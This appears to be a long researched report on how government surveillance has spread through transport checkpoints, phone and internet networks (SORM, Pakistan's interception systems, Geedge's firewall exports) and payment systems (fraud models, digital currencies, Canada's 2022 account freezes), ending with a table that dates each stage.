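Searching a crowd takes far more comparisons than checking passports at a gate. In the 12 Croydon deployments with detailed records, police software compared about 262,000 faces with a list of about 17,000, or some 4.5 billion comparisons. A passport gate would make about 262,000 for the same number of people. Errors also have different consequences. A gate that wrongly rejects someone sends them to an officer's desk, and one that wrongly accepts someone lets an impostor through. In a crowd search, a wrong match can get a passer-by stopped. Some stations do search crowds,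 notably in Moscow's metro, but a count of "airports with facial recognition" consists mostly of airports using the simpler passport check.

The US Congress ordered a border entry and exit system in 1996, and officers began taking visitors' fingerprints and photographs at airports in 2004. For departures, Customs and Border Protection gathers the passport and visa pictures of the people booked on a flight, so software may compare each face with about 300 others. A rule in force since 26 December 2025 allows the agency to photograph all foreigners entering or leaving the country. The agency says it deletes US citizens' pictures within 12 hours, but it can keep foreigners' pictures for up to 75 years. Keeping pictures that long matters more for surveillance than matching faces at the gate, because later software can search them.

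The European Union's Entry/Exit System replaces passport stamps for short-stay visitors from outside the bloc. It stores a facial image, fingerprints, and the date and place of each crossing, normally for three years. It began operating on 12 October 2025, and the EU set 10 April 2026 as the date for full use at the external borders of 29 countries. The rollout rules let governments suspend parts of the checks at busy times after that date, an allowance due to end in September 2026. The system also flags people who have stayed longer than 90 days in any 180-day period. This calculation requires only entry and exit dates, but the biometrics make it harder to evade detection by travelling on a second passport.

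India's DigiYatra, which uses face matching for domestic flights, opened at Delhi, Bengaluru and Varanasi airports in December 2022. Passengers who choose to join store an identity document and a selfie on their phone and send them to the airport before flying. Cameras then check their faces at the terminal door, security and the boarding gate. The system automates an existing check, since guards at Indian airports already compared every passenger's ticket with an identity document. The operator says airports delete the data within 24 hours of departure. Passengers have to trust that this happens and that joining will stay voluntary once the ordinary queue gets slower.

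### Control through tickets and health codes

China has used transport to control people in ways that involve very little recognition software. Rules from 2010 let courts bar people from buying air tickets if they ignore a judgment against them, often over an unpaid debt. The supreme court launched a public blacklist of defaulters in 2013 and extended the ban to high-speed trains in 2015.

Enforcement relies on real-name tickets. A court enters the debtor's national identity number on the list. When someone tries to buy a ticket, the booking system looks up the number and refuses the sale if it finds a match. Official figures for 2018 put refusals at about 17.5 million for flights and 5.5 million for trains, including refusals of people on some other blacklists. The system reaches the enforce stage at purchase, before the passenger comes near a camera. Face gates at stations help a little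 by making it harder to travel on a friend's ticket.

The health codes of the Covid-19 pandemic worked in a similar way. A phone app showed green, yellow or red, and people needed green to board a train or enter many buildings. In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan province froze withdrawals. That June, many depositors who planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, found that their codes had turned red.

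The city's disciplinary body later reported that officials had arranged red codes for 1,317 depositors, and it punished five of those officials. Of the depositors, 446 had scanned a venue's code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside the city and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that someone had sent them. Officials chose this group, which no virus model would have picked out, and the app could restrict their movements because every station and shop was already checking it.

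Recognition software adds most where people pass without showing identification, as on a road or in a square. A government doesn't need it where it can make people show identification at the door. The table lists the furthest stage each system has reached and when.

| System | Furthest stage | Date | Recognition software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartford Tunnel trial | Identify, for wanted vehicles | 1982 | Plates |
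| City of London cordon | Enforce | 1993–1997 | Plates |
| London congestion charge | Enforce | 2003 | Plates |
| Flock network | Enforce | Soon after 2017 | Plates and vehicle descriptions |
| British passport gates | Identify | 2008 | One face, one photograph |
| US entry and exit checks | Identify, with an officer deciding on entry | 2004 on entry; rule for all foreigners from December 2025 | Fingerprints, later faces |
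| EU Entry/Exit System | Identify, with an officer deciding on entry | October 2025 | Faces and fingerprints |
| DigiYatra | Identify | December 2022 | Faces of passengers who join |
| Chinese travel bans | Enforce | Early 2010s for flights, 2015 for high-speed trains | None needed |
| Henan health codes | Enforce | June 2022 | None needed |

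## How far has it spread through telephone and internet networks?

A phone leaves records wherever it has a signal, while a plate reader records cars only where someone has installed one. Phone companies were keeping those records and giving police and intelligence agencies access to them before most cities had networked their cameras. It is much harder to tell how many governments now use AI on these records, because most of the evidence comes from leaks.

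### What the network keeps anyway

A mobile operator typically logs both numbers, the time, the length and the mast used for every call or text. For internet use, it logs the IP address it assigned to the phone and the amount of data used, and it can also log the addresses the phone contacted. A mast may cover a few hundred metres in a city centre or several kilometres in the countryside, so these records usually place someone in a neighbourhood rather than a building.

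Phone logs are small. If a country has 50 million phones and each produces 100 entries a day of 100 bytes each, the logs total 500 gigabytes a day, about as much as a dozen high-definition street cameras produce.

### Access by law

The US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires phone companies to build their networks so that they can isolate one customer's calls and call records and deliver them to the police. The police normally need a court order, and a phone company employee has to switch on the interception. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended the requirement to providers of broadband and some internet calling services.

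Russia's SORM, an interception system dating from the mid-1990s, lets the security service, the FSB, intercept communications without involving the phone company's employees. The operator pays for equipment that links its network to the FSB, and an FSB officer chooses the targets from a remote terminal. Russian law requires a court order, but the officer doesn't have to show it to the operator. SORM covered telephones first and the internet by about 2000. Since 2018, operators have also had to store the content of calls and messages for up to six months, and records of who contacted whom for three years.

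By the late 1990s, telecoms networks in both countries had reached the connect stage, although American police could connect only to the lines named in an order. None of this early telephone access needed AI. China's Skynet camera programme began later, in 2005, and Nairobi's cameras went live in 2015.

Encrypted apps have since weakened both systems, because telecom operators carry the messages but can't read them. In August 2025 Russia restricted voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram. The regulator cited fraud, but the restriction probably also pushes people towards services that the FSB can access.

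In the United States, foreign spies have exploited the access built for the police. American officials disclosed in 2024 that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into several phone companies and, in some cases, reached their interception systems. Cimpanu's newsletter *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* (2026) cites a report that T-Mobile staff had to cut a cable by hand to stop the group from getting further into its network. The FCC ruled in January 2025 that the 1994 law requiring phone companies to build in police access also obliges them to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November.

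### Putting a name to the number

The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, counted more than 150 countries with compulsory SIM registration at the start of the 2020s. The United States, Britain and Canada are among the exceptions. The total is well above the 97 countries with any AI surveillance in the 2022 Carnegie index, but the GSMA counted legal requirements, which may exist in countries where nobody analyses the records.

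At first, shopkeepers often registered customers by copying down an identity document, and many of the names were false. Governments have responded by checking customers against national identity databases. After militants killed more than 140 people at a school in Peshawar in December 2014, Pakistan ordered subscribers to confirm roughly 100 million SIM cards with a fingerprint, which shops compared with the records of NADRA, the national identity authority. Nigeria told subscribers in December 2020 to link their lines to a national identity number, and in April 2022 it barred more than 70 million unlinked lines from making calls.

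Face checks are now replacing or supplementing fingerprints in SIM registration. China has required a face scan for new SIM cards since December 2019, Russia has required biometrics from foreigners who buy one since January 2025, and South Korea began a trial of face checks for new lines in December 2025. Mexico's Supreme Court struck down a biometric phone register in 2022, but in January 2026 the country began linking phone lines to people's national population numbers.

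The AI in these checks only compares one face with one record, as a passport gate does, but it lets an operator put names to the call logs it already holds. Some of the names will still be wrong, because people buy SIM cards that dealers registered to someone else.

### How equipment reads internet traffic

Internet traffic travels in packets. Each packet has a header with the sender's and recipient's addresses, and a payload with a piece of an email, web page or film. Routers need only the header to forward the packet, but deep packet inspection equipment also reads the payload.

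Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) uses leaked diagrams to describe how traffic is inspected in a Yangon data centre of the internet provider Frontiir. A device taps the incoming optical fibre and protects the connection if the inspection equipment fails. Boxes from the Chinese company Geedge Networks then analyse, filter and log the traffic, and two switches pass the logs to servers where staff can search them. A separate private link lets a command centre manage the boxes remotely.

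Inspection software generally groups packets into connections, identifies the kind of traffic each one carries, and checks the result against a list of rules. Depending on the rule, it lets the connection through, logs it, slows it down or cuts it off. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026) reports that China's national firewall blocks internet addresses, looks for forbidden site names and inspects unencrypted web requests. The firewall also sends false answers when a phone looks up the numerical address of a banned site, so the phone never finds it.

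Encryption hides much of this, but not all. If someone reads a newspaper article on their phone over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that most websites use, the operator can't see which article it is, but it can see the time, the amount of data and usually the newspaper's name. The name is visible because browsers typically send it unencrypted at the start of the connection. A newer standard encrypts the name as well, but many sites don't use it yet.

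If he uses a virtual private network (VPN), his phone encrypts everything and sends it to one server, which passes it on. The operator then sees only his connection to that server. Justice For Myanmar reports that Geedge also advertises that it can decrypt some HTTPS traffic. That generally works only if the phone accepts a false security certificate, which a modern browser should refuse or at least warn about.

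Batke and Edelson (2026), in *Behind the Great Firewall*, analysed leaked weekly reports that Geedge wrote in the first seven months of 2023 about a field test on two mobile networks in Xinjiang, the heavily policed region in north-west China. Geedge could see which foreign apps people reached through state-approved VPNs. When people used black-market VPNs, it could tell that the traffic was going abroad but couldn't see its destination.

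About 48,000 users a day connected to Google, but they exchanged an average of only 1.7 megabytes each, less than a search takes, so most of those connections had probably failed. Batke and Edelson conclude that a few per cent of China's internet users have a VPN, rather than the third of the population that some earlier estimates implied. Fear may keep VPN use lower in Xinjiang than elsewhere, but they expect the national figure to be below 10 per cent even if use is two or three times as high in the rest of the country.

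### Where machine learning comes in

Encryption hides the contents of internet traffic but leaves the size, timing and direction of the packets visible. An internet call sends small packets in both directions at regular intervals, while a film arrives in large bursts with pauses between them. Engineers record traffic from known apps and train a classifier to recognize each app's pattern. They can then use it to guess what an encrypted connection is for, or whether it belongs to a VPN, without reading its contents.

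Simple arithmetic can sometimes do the same job without a trained model. In November 2021 China's firewall began blocking connections that looked too random. In well-encrypted data about half the bits are ones, or four in every eight. Outside researchers sent test traffic and worked out that the firewall flagged a connection if its first packet averaged between 3.4 and 4.6 ones in every eight bits. It let through traffic that began with readable characters or looked like ordinary HTTPS.

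Any test for VPN traffic also flags some ordinary traffic. Suppose that 3% of connections use a VPN, and a classifier detects 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million connections, it would flag 28,500 VPN connections and 9,700 others. If all of these were blocked, about a quarter of the blocked connections would not be VPNs, and businesses would complain. China's firewall can reduce such errors through active probing, which means connecting to the suspicious server itself and checking how it responds.

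Phone calls are harder to monitor than written messages, because someone has to listen to them or turn them into text. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), show that the agency could search recorded calls for spoken words by 2006. The public learned of this in 2015.

Snowden's documents also contain the best-known case of machine learning on call records. NSA slides from 2012 described a program called Skynet, which is unrelated to China's camera network of the same name. It analysed the phone records of 55 million people in Pakistan to find al-Qaeda couriers, using features such as travel patterns and frequent changes of SIM card. One version missed half of the known couriers and wrongly flagged 0.18% of everyone else.

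An error rate of 0.18% across 55 million people still amounts to 99,000 people. One of the highest scores went to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose trips to interview militants made his phone records look much like those of someone carrying their messages. The slides are good evidence that an intelligence agency was using machine learning to analyse phone records by 2012. They also complicate any count by country, because an American agency was analysing phones in Pakistan.

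### Pakistan's two systems

Pakistan's agencies run one system that taps phones and another that filters the internet. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) documents both, using trade records, leaked files and interviews.

Pakistan's phone surveillance system is called the Lawful Intercept Management System. When an official enters a phone number, the system gives access to its calls, texts and location. According to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025), it also shows the full pages a user visits on unencrypted websites, but only which site they visit if the connection is encrypted. Mobile operators must install the system to get a licence. The German company Utimaco supplied the software, and Datafusion, in the United Arab Emirates, supplied the monitoring centres where officers view the results. Trade records show shipments from 2014 to 2024.

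Pakistan's system can tap 2% of the population at once, or more than four million people. Asia News Network's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems* (2025) quotes an Amnesty technologist as saying that the number of phones could be higher, because all four big mobile operators have had to connect to the system. Both figures refer to capacity, and nobody outside the agencies knows how many phones they actually tap.

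If four million people each spent ten minutes a day on the phone, they would produce about 670,000 hours of calls. Listening to all of it would take about 83,000 people working eight-hour days. At a hypothetical ten cents per hour of audio, speech recognition would transcribe it for $67,000 a day. Software could therefore turn a system for tapping chosen people into one that searches the calls of everyone it taps, but Amnesty International does not mention transcription in its main findings.

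Amnesty International reports that court records show no sign of the warrants that Pakistani law requires. Since 2024, intelligence officers above a certain rank have had unlimited access without a warrant. "We cannot refuse requests for information if they come from the military," a telecoms insider said.

The internet filter, called the Web Monitoring System, began with a tender in 2018. It is the $18.5 million purchase that Feldstein described, and the Canadian company Sandvine supplied the technology. Officials wanted it to crawl the web and find "immoral" content by keyword, but the technology of the time couldn't do that, so they mainly got a system for blocking sites.

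Sandvine pulled out in 2023 and Geedge replaced it. The first version of Geedge's filter reused some of Sandvine's equipment, along with American devices that tap optical fibres. By December 2023 the filter was at four points in the network, including a landing station for undersea cables, and held 650,000 web address entries. It can block VPNs and insert spyware into unencrypted web traffic. With the help of NADRA's records, it can also show who visited a website and from which phone and SIM card. The fingerprint checks of 2015 therefore allow the filter to reveal much more about users.

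The government held no public tender for the second filter. Amnesty International cites press reports that the government redirected five billion rupees, about $18 million, to the wider programme it was part of. That is roughly seven cents per inhabitant, compared with about $2 for Nigeria's street cameras. A country's foreign internet traffic passes through a handful of buildings, so a government can inspect it from far fewer places than it would need to watch the streets.

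### The Geedge leak

Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall, founded Geedge in 2018. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* reports that at least 500 gigabytes of files from the company and a related state laboratory were released on 11 September 2025. By then, a group of media and human rights organisations had spent most of a year working on more than 100,000 of the documents.

The research group InterSecLab found that the Chinese company Geedge had contracts with Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country it could not identify. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) says Kazakhstan was the first foreign customer and work in Ethiopia began around 2021, during the Tigray war. Within China, Geedge had projects in Xinjiang, Fujian and Jiangsu, where it worked on detecting scams.

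The files show that Myanmar's system grew from six telecoms companies in 2022 to at least 13 by 2024, with equipment in 26 data centres. The military government's command centres in Yangon and Naypyidaw can set rules for all of them, in a country with 33.4 million internet users. Geedge supplied a list of 55 apps to block first, including Signal and popular VPNs. Frontiir denies having the equipment, but Justice For Myanmar and InterSecLab conclude from the files that the denial is false.

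The listed functions sound like AI. InterSecLab's summary, quoted by OSnews, includes following phones in real time, flagging unusual traffic and giving internet users reputation scores. Global Voices also describes alerts for when someone changes a SIM card, enters a certain area or uses a foreign app, and a tool called Cyber Narrator that maps a person's contacts.

Most of these functions could run on ordinary rules. A program can detect a new SIM card just by comparing two numbers. If a mast hardly ever serves more than 500 phones on a weekday afternoon, a program can report a gathering whenever the count passes 520. A reputation score might add ten points for using a VPN and five for calling abroad. Geedge may well have used machine learning for some of these functions, but a list of them doesn't show whether it did.

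The documents are also weak evidence of use. Global Voices describes the alerts and the detection of gatherings as features being tested in Xinjiang. Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* describes the area alerts as still in development and the tracking of groups as a design. The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* notes that foreign customers can receive new functions through software updates. Myanmar's package came with monthly updates for three years, so a function tested in Xinjiang could reach Naypyidaw without another shipment, though officers there might not use it.

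The leaked source code is better evidence than the sales material. For *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (2026), Ablove, Walker and colleagues built and ran a copy of the company's main product. They describe which kinds of traffic it can interpret and how operators write its blocking rules. Most of this is the older sort of automation. Cimpanu reports that the code matched one of three known systems in China's own firewall that send false answers to address lookups, so other suppliers presumably built the rest. Ablove and colleagues also found the code badly put together. For example, updating a database made a core program restart.

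Myanmar's military reached the enforce stage without any of this, using ordinary phone records. Justice For Myanmar cites leaked documents about Telenor, a Norwegian company that ran one of the country's mobile networks at the time of the 2021 coup. The documents indicate that the authorities obtained traffic data on 1,300 customers or had their phones blocked. Justice For Myanmar links Telenor data to the arrest of two democracy activists, Jimmy and Phyo Zeyar Thaw, whom the military later executed. Police arrested both in late 2021, months before Geedge began its pilot in the country.

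### How much of it is AI, and since when?

The answer depends on what counts as AI. If any software that classifies traffic counts, then Pakistan had it by 2018 in the form of deep packet inspection. If the software must have learned from examples, the strongest public evidence concerns American intelligence's call searches and Skynet program. Pakistan's agencies and Geedge's customers could plausibly use machine learning, which is inexpensive, but the evidence mostly shows them logging data, looking up numbers and matching names against lists. Telephone and internet networks are a clear leader at the record and connect stages, but their lead at the analyse stage rests largely on older automation.

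Dates are hard to establish because the public usually learns of a system years after it starts. The NSA's call searches became public nine years after they began. In Pakistan, a court case revealed in 2024 that the interception system was being used without warrants, according to Amnesty International's *Sombras de control* (2025). That was ten years after the earliest shipments in the trade records. The leaked files don't settle the dates either. Global Voices dates Geedge's work in Myanmar to 2023, while Justice For Myanmar found a pilot there between June and November 2022.

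Researchers can detect blocking from outside by trying to open websites, but they usually test standard lists of sites. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) compares 6.9 million domains from the leaked files with the two lists that researchers use most. Researchers can easily miss a blocked site that is on neither list. Interception is even harder to detect, because a tap that only copies traffic changes nothing that a user or researcher could measure. Ablove and colleagues found quirks in Geedge's code that could help others recognise its filters in more countries. The quirks would not show when a filter's owner added a program that learns from the logs.

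## How far has it spread through payments?

Banks began running neural networks on card payments in 1992, 26 years before Nairobi's police could match faces. HNC Software, a San Diego company, introduced the system, Falcon, that September. Payments therefore reached the analyse stage long before most cities had connected their cameras. But banks bought Falcon to stop thieves, and its scores stayed with the banks.

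### Neural networks against card fraud

When a shopper pays by card, the shop's terminal sends a request for approval to the bank that issued the card. Falcon converted details of the purchase into numbers and combined them, using weights learned from past purchases, into a score for the likelihood of fraud. The bank could then decline the purchase or phone the cardholder. According to American Banker's *neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*, HNC rated each account with two models, one trained on fraud against all of HNC's clients and another that tracked the individual cardholder's habits.

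A single bank has too few examples of each kind of fraud to train such a model well. Machine Learning Times describes how a small group of competing banks pooled their data through HNC. Early users included First USA Bank and First Data Resources, the largest outside processor of card payments. The card networks came later, and *HNC Software and MasterCard to Use Neural Network Technology for Fraud Detection* (1998) reports that MasterCard announced its own service in August 1998. FICO bought HNC in 2002, and FICO's *Fraud Prevention* states that Falcon now covers more than four billion cards, with over 10,000 institutions contributing data.

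Card fraud suits machine learning because victims label the data. A cardholder who finds a strange purchase on a statement disputes it, and within weeks the bank has a confirmed example of fraud. Money laundering doesn't produce labels this way, because nobody disputes the deposit when a drug dealer pays cash into a restaurant's account.

Governments started early too. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury since the 1970s. In March 1993 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial intelligence unit, began using an AI system to link about 200,000 reported transactions a week and pick out people worth investigating. The system applied rules written by experts, and it covered large cash transactions rather than everyday purchases. Still, a government agency had reached the identify stage in payments a year before Congress passed the 1994 law on phone interception.

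### From a payment to a report

Transaction monitoring for money laundering starts when someone opens an account. The bank checks an identity document, asks about the customer's work and expected income, and assigns a risk rating. Software then checks the customer's payments against a set of rules. A typical rule flags several cash deposits just below the reporting threshold. Many banks add a score from a machine-learning model, which also compares each customer with similar customers.

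If a payment breaks a rule or its risk score is too high, the software creates an alert. An analyst reads the account's history and closes most alerts. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a report with the national financial intelligence unit, which may pass it to the police or tax officials. The bank is generally not allowed to tell the customer about the report.

Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. In one month, its rules flag half of the launderers and 2% of everyone else. That produces 500 correct alerts and 19,980 false ones, so about 2.4% of the alerts concern a launderer. At half an hour per alert, reviewing them takes about 70 full-time staff. If a score learned from data flags the same 500 launderers but only 0.5% of the others, the false alerts fall to 4,995 and about 20 people can do the work. The bank could save about 50 salaries,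 or it could lower the threshold and examine far more customers for the same money.

Real figures are in the same range. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, an American lobby group, 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up about 4% of the reports. The others may still be useful, because police can search them years later. But regulators punish banks for missing launderers and hardly ever for reporting innocent people, so banks have good reason to report too much.

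HSBC says a system it developed with Google cut its alerts by more than 60% and found two to four times as much suspicious activity. Nobody knows how many launderers the old and new methods both missed. Models like this usually learn from analysts' earlier decisions, so they may well miss the same kinds of laundering the analysts did.

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of responding British financial firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022, and a third used it to detect fraud. Figures for public authorities are harder to find. In December 2024, India's central bank announced MuleHunter.AI, a machine-learning tool that helps banks find accounts that criminals use to pass on stolen money. India's financial intelligence unit also uses machine learning to rank the reports it receives.

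More than 170 financial intelligence units belong to the Egmont Group, their international association, but as with SIM registration, that count isn't evidence of AI use. The 19 American banks spent about $2.4 billion a year on these checks, more than the 11 African governments in the 2026 study spent in total on street surveillance. A ranking by government spending would omit the banks' spending.

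### What different systems let a state see and do

The main difference between payment systems is who holds the records.

| System | Who holds the records | What the state can see | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts | Each bank | Reports from banks, and full records on demand | Order a freeze |
| Mobile money | Usually a phone company | The same, plus a phone number and a rough location | Order the company to block the wallet or the line |
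| Alipay and WeChat Pay | The two companies and a central clearing platform | Payments that cross the platform, and company records on demand | Order a freeze |
| UPI (India) | Banks and a company they own | Records on demand | Order a freeze |
| Pix (Brazil) | Banks and the central bank | Transfers that the central bank settles | Order a freeze, or make banks return stolen money |
| Digital rouble | The central bank | Every transaction | Act on the account directly |

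Mobile money lets people hold and send money by phone without a bank account. Kenya's M-PESA, which began in 2007, belongs to Safaricom, the company that built Nairobi's police camera network. Customers register with an identity document, so Safaricom knows who paid whom, and it can tell from its phone masts roughly where the sender was. Unless the law requires it to keep these records separate, Safaricom alone can tell the police who made a payment and from which neighbourhood, without using AI.

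In China, Alipay introduced payment by face at a KFC restaurant in Hangzhou in September 2017. A camera with a depth sensor checks that a real person is present, and software compares the face with the customer's enrolled picture. In the first version, customers also entered a phone number, so the software had to compare the face with only one picture, as a passport gate does. Moscow's metro has a similar system for fares.

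Paying by face adds less to surveillance than it seems to, because Alipay already knew who was paying. It gives the company a clear picture that it can link to a name and a bank account, but the Chinese state has its own identity photographs. A rule that took effect in 2018 probably mattered more, because it made Alipay and WeChat Pay send payments involving bank accounts through a clearing platform supervised by the central bank. Since 2014, Chinese courts have also been able to find and freeze debtors' bank balances online using only an identity number.

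India's UPI and Brazil's Pix move money between bank accounts within seconds. UPI handled 20 billion payments in August 2025. The central operator of a payment system can find patterns that no single bank could. In Project Hertha, a 2025 test using simulated payments, the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England found that analysis across a whole payment system helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts.

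The public may resist even modest government access to payment data. Brazil's tax authority extended its reporting rules to payment apps in January 2025. The apps had to report monthly totals above 5,000 reais, not individual purchases, but false rumours of a tax on Pix spread so widely that the government withdrew the rule within weeks. It restored the reporting duty that August, after police found that a criminal gang was moving money through payment firms.

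### The digital yuan and the digital rouble

A central bank digital currency is electronic money that a central bank issues for public use, though China's version has recently become more like an ordinary bank deposit. Since the start of 2026, digital yuan (e-CNY) in a commercial bank's wallet has been a liability of that bank, according to China Daily's *China upgrades e-CNY infrastructure for digital deposit era* (2026). Wallets registered under a real name now earn interest, which gives people a reason to identify themselves.

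By the end of September 2026, e-CNY transactions had reached 4.3 billion, worth about 31 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China upgrades digital yuan system to expand payment, smart contract services* (2026). The 99.67 million transactions in September were worth 1.87 trillion yuan, or about 18,800 yuan ($2,800) each, twice the average of a year earlier. Businesses and public bodies presumably account for most of that value. There was one transaction that month for every 14 people in China, and UPI handles about 200 times as many transactions a month. The e-CNY therefore still reveals little about ordinary shopping.

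In October 2026 the e-CNY's operator released a framework for smart contracts, programs that pay automatically once set conditions are met. *China rüstet die Infrastruktur für e-CNY auf* (2026) adds that the new central platform includes data services and "intelligent" risk controls, which could use either machine learning or ordinary rules.

Critics fear that governments will make savings expire or block purchases they dislike. Expiry has a limited precedent. In October 2020, 50,000 people in Shenzhen each won 200 digital yuan in a lottery, and the authorities took back whatever the winners hadn't spent within a week. This was more like a shop voucher expiring than someone's wages being cancelled. The most basic wallets offer some anonymity because they require only a phone number. But Chinese phone numbers are registered to names, so this anonymity depends on a rule barring phone companies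 from passing those names to the central bank.

Russia's digital rouble went into general use on 1 September 2026. Customers reach it through their banking apps, but their accounts are on the central bank's platform. According to Meduza's *Russia’s ‘digital ruble’ goes live on September 1. Here’s what we know*, the system is designed to let both the central bank and Rosfinmonitoring, the agency that fights money laundering, see the transactions. Smart contracts, which could for example release a buyer's money when a flat changes hands, are planned but not yet available. Meduza calls limits on what people may buy, such as child benefit that can be spent only on approved goods, a theoretical danger.

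Russians have so far made few payments in digital roubles, so there is little to monitor. They opened 220,000 wallets in the first month, although the central bank had expected only 60,000 by the end of the year (Российская газета, *Число пользователей цифрового рубля превысило прогнозы ЦБ. Как будет развиваться сервис*, 2026). The total exceeded 300,000 by the end of October, and the most common transaction was topping up a wallet (Алешин, *"Известия": цифровым рублем обзавелись более 300 тысяч граждан и организаций РФ*, 2026). The central bank's third-quarter report lists just over 15,000 payments worth 10 million roubles in total, or about $8 each (ПРАЙМ, *Россияне совершили более 15 тысяч операций цифровыми рублями*, 2026). That is one payment for every 15 wallets opened in the first month.

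Individuals can choose whether to use the digital rouble. BFM.ru's *ЦБ* reports that retail chains with yearly revenue above 120 million roubles must accept it, and that smaller sellers will have to later. Use could grow quickly if the state began paying wages or pensions in digital roubles by default, but for now recipients have to agree to it.

### Canada's frozen accounts

Canada showed in 2022 that a government can act against protesters through their ordinary bank accounts. Early that year, a convoy of drivers blocked streets in Ottawa, and other protesters blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, which no government had used before. It then ordered banks and other financial firms to stop dealing with any "designated person". Department of Justice Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* defines the term as anyone engaged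 "directly or indirectly" in activities that the emergency regulations prohibited. Banks could freeze an account without a court order.

Official counts differ slightly. Public Safety Canada's *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022) lists 246 frozen financial products as of 23 February, as well as 253 Bitcoin addresses that the authorities shared with currency exchanges. Richard Bilodeau, a finance department official, told a parliamentary committee that banks had frozen about 260 accounts holding C$7.8 million, an average of about C$30,000 each, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Officials stressed that nobody had seized the money. The owners couldn't reach it until the banks lifted the freezes, which they appear to have done in every case.

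People chose the targets, without relying on software to pick them. The federal police, the RCMP, gave banks a list of protest "influencers" and of owners and drivers who refused to move their vehicles. RCMP's *Statement on the freezing of financial accounts* (2022) denies that the list included donors. According to another transcript on openparliament.ca, RCMP officer Michel Arcand testified that the names came from intelligence gathered by police forces. The banks then had to find those names among their customers, which requires an ordinary search rather than AI.

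Payments therefore reached the enforce stage within days and with almost no AI. In Croydon, officers had to find and stop each of the 173 people they arrested, but a bank employee can freeze an account from a desk. AI could make a larger difference in choosing targets. A government that wanted to pursue everyone "indirectly" involved could use software to search donations and phone records for thousands of names.

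Canadian authorities have disagreed about whether the emergency was lawful. A public inquiry under Paul Rouleau concluded that the government had met the threshold for invoking the Emergencies Act, although better policing could have avoided the need (CTV News, *9 things you might have missed in the Emergencies Act inquiry report*). In 2024, Federal Court judge Richard Mosley ruled on four lawsuits and found that invoking the act was unreasonable (Mach, 2026, *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act*).

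The Federal Court of Appeal agreed with Mosley on 16 January 2026. According to the summary in *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the court accepted that the economic order had a pressing purpose but found that the duty to disclose breached the right against unreasonable search. Banks had to report property that they had "reason to believe" belonged to a designated person, without a warrant or a set procedure. So the court objected to the surveillance of accounts rather than to freezing them as such.

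The Supreme Court agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, according to *Emergencies Act Case* (2026), a statement by the CCLA, the civil liberties association that brought one of the lawsuits. Even Mosley's ruling came almost two years after the banks unfroze the accounts, too late to help anyone who had missed a rent payment.

### Protection and exclusion

The benefits of monitoring are clearest for fraud. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, estimates that its members stopped £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, about two-thirds of what criminals attempted. The figure is the industry's own, but banks have good reason to measure fraud carefully because they lose money when they get it wrong. The case is much weaker for money laundering. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal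 money moving through the financial system. Monitoring may also deter some crime, which seizures don't measure.

Digital payments also help people whom banks have ignored. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that the mobile money service M-PESA had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of extreme poverty, partly because relatives could send money quickly in a crisis. A company can't easily offer such a service without records, because it has to know whose balance to change. But the service can work without giving the state routine access to those records.

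Identity checks keep people who can't prove who they are from opening payment accounts. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Governments can also cut off opponents who already have accounts. In November 2020 Nigeria's central bank obtained a court order to freeze the accounts of about 20 people and organisations linked to protests against police brutality.

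Bystanders can lose access to their accounts too. In 2023, account holders in the Indian state of Kerala complained to the High Court that banks had frozen their whole accounts at the request of police, because the accounts had received money from a suspected fraud through UPI. The court told the banks to freeze only the disputed sum.

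## Which layer comes first, and why?

Roads came first by date. British scientists tested a plate reader against a list of wanted vehicles in 1982, ten years before banks ran neural networks on card payments and about twenty years before two British towns tried facial recognition. Telecoms and payments lead by the number of countries that collect records and identify customers, but nobody has counted how many countries analyse those records with AI. The order by spending differs from country to country.

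### The order by date

The table shows the earliest date with reasonable evidence for each stage, anywhere in the world. H (high confidence) means the date comes from official, court or leaked documents. M (medium) means it comes from press reports or later histories. L (low) means the date is the latest possible one, so the layer may have reached that stage much earlier.

| Layer | Record | Connect | Analyse | Identify | Enforce |
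|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | By about 2003 (L) | By about 2003 (L) | By about 2003 (L) | By about 2003 (M) | By 2021 (L) |
| Transport | 1982 (M) | 1993–1997 (M) | 1982 (M) | 1982, for wanted vehicles (M) | 1993–1997 (M) |
| Telecoms | Before 1994 (L) | Mid-1990s (M) | 2006 (H) | Mid-1990s, for chosen lines (M) | By 2021 (L) |
| Payments | By the 1970s (L) | 1970s, for large cash sums (M) | 1992 (M) | 1993 (M) | By 2014 (L) |

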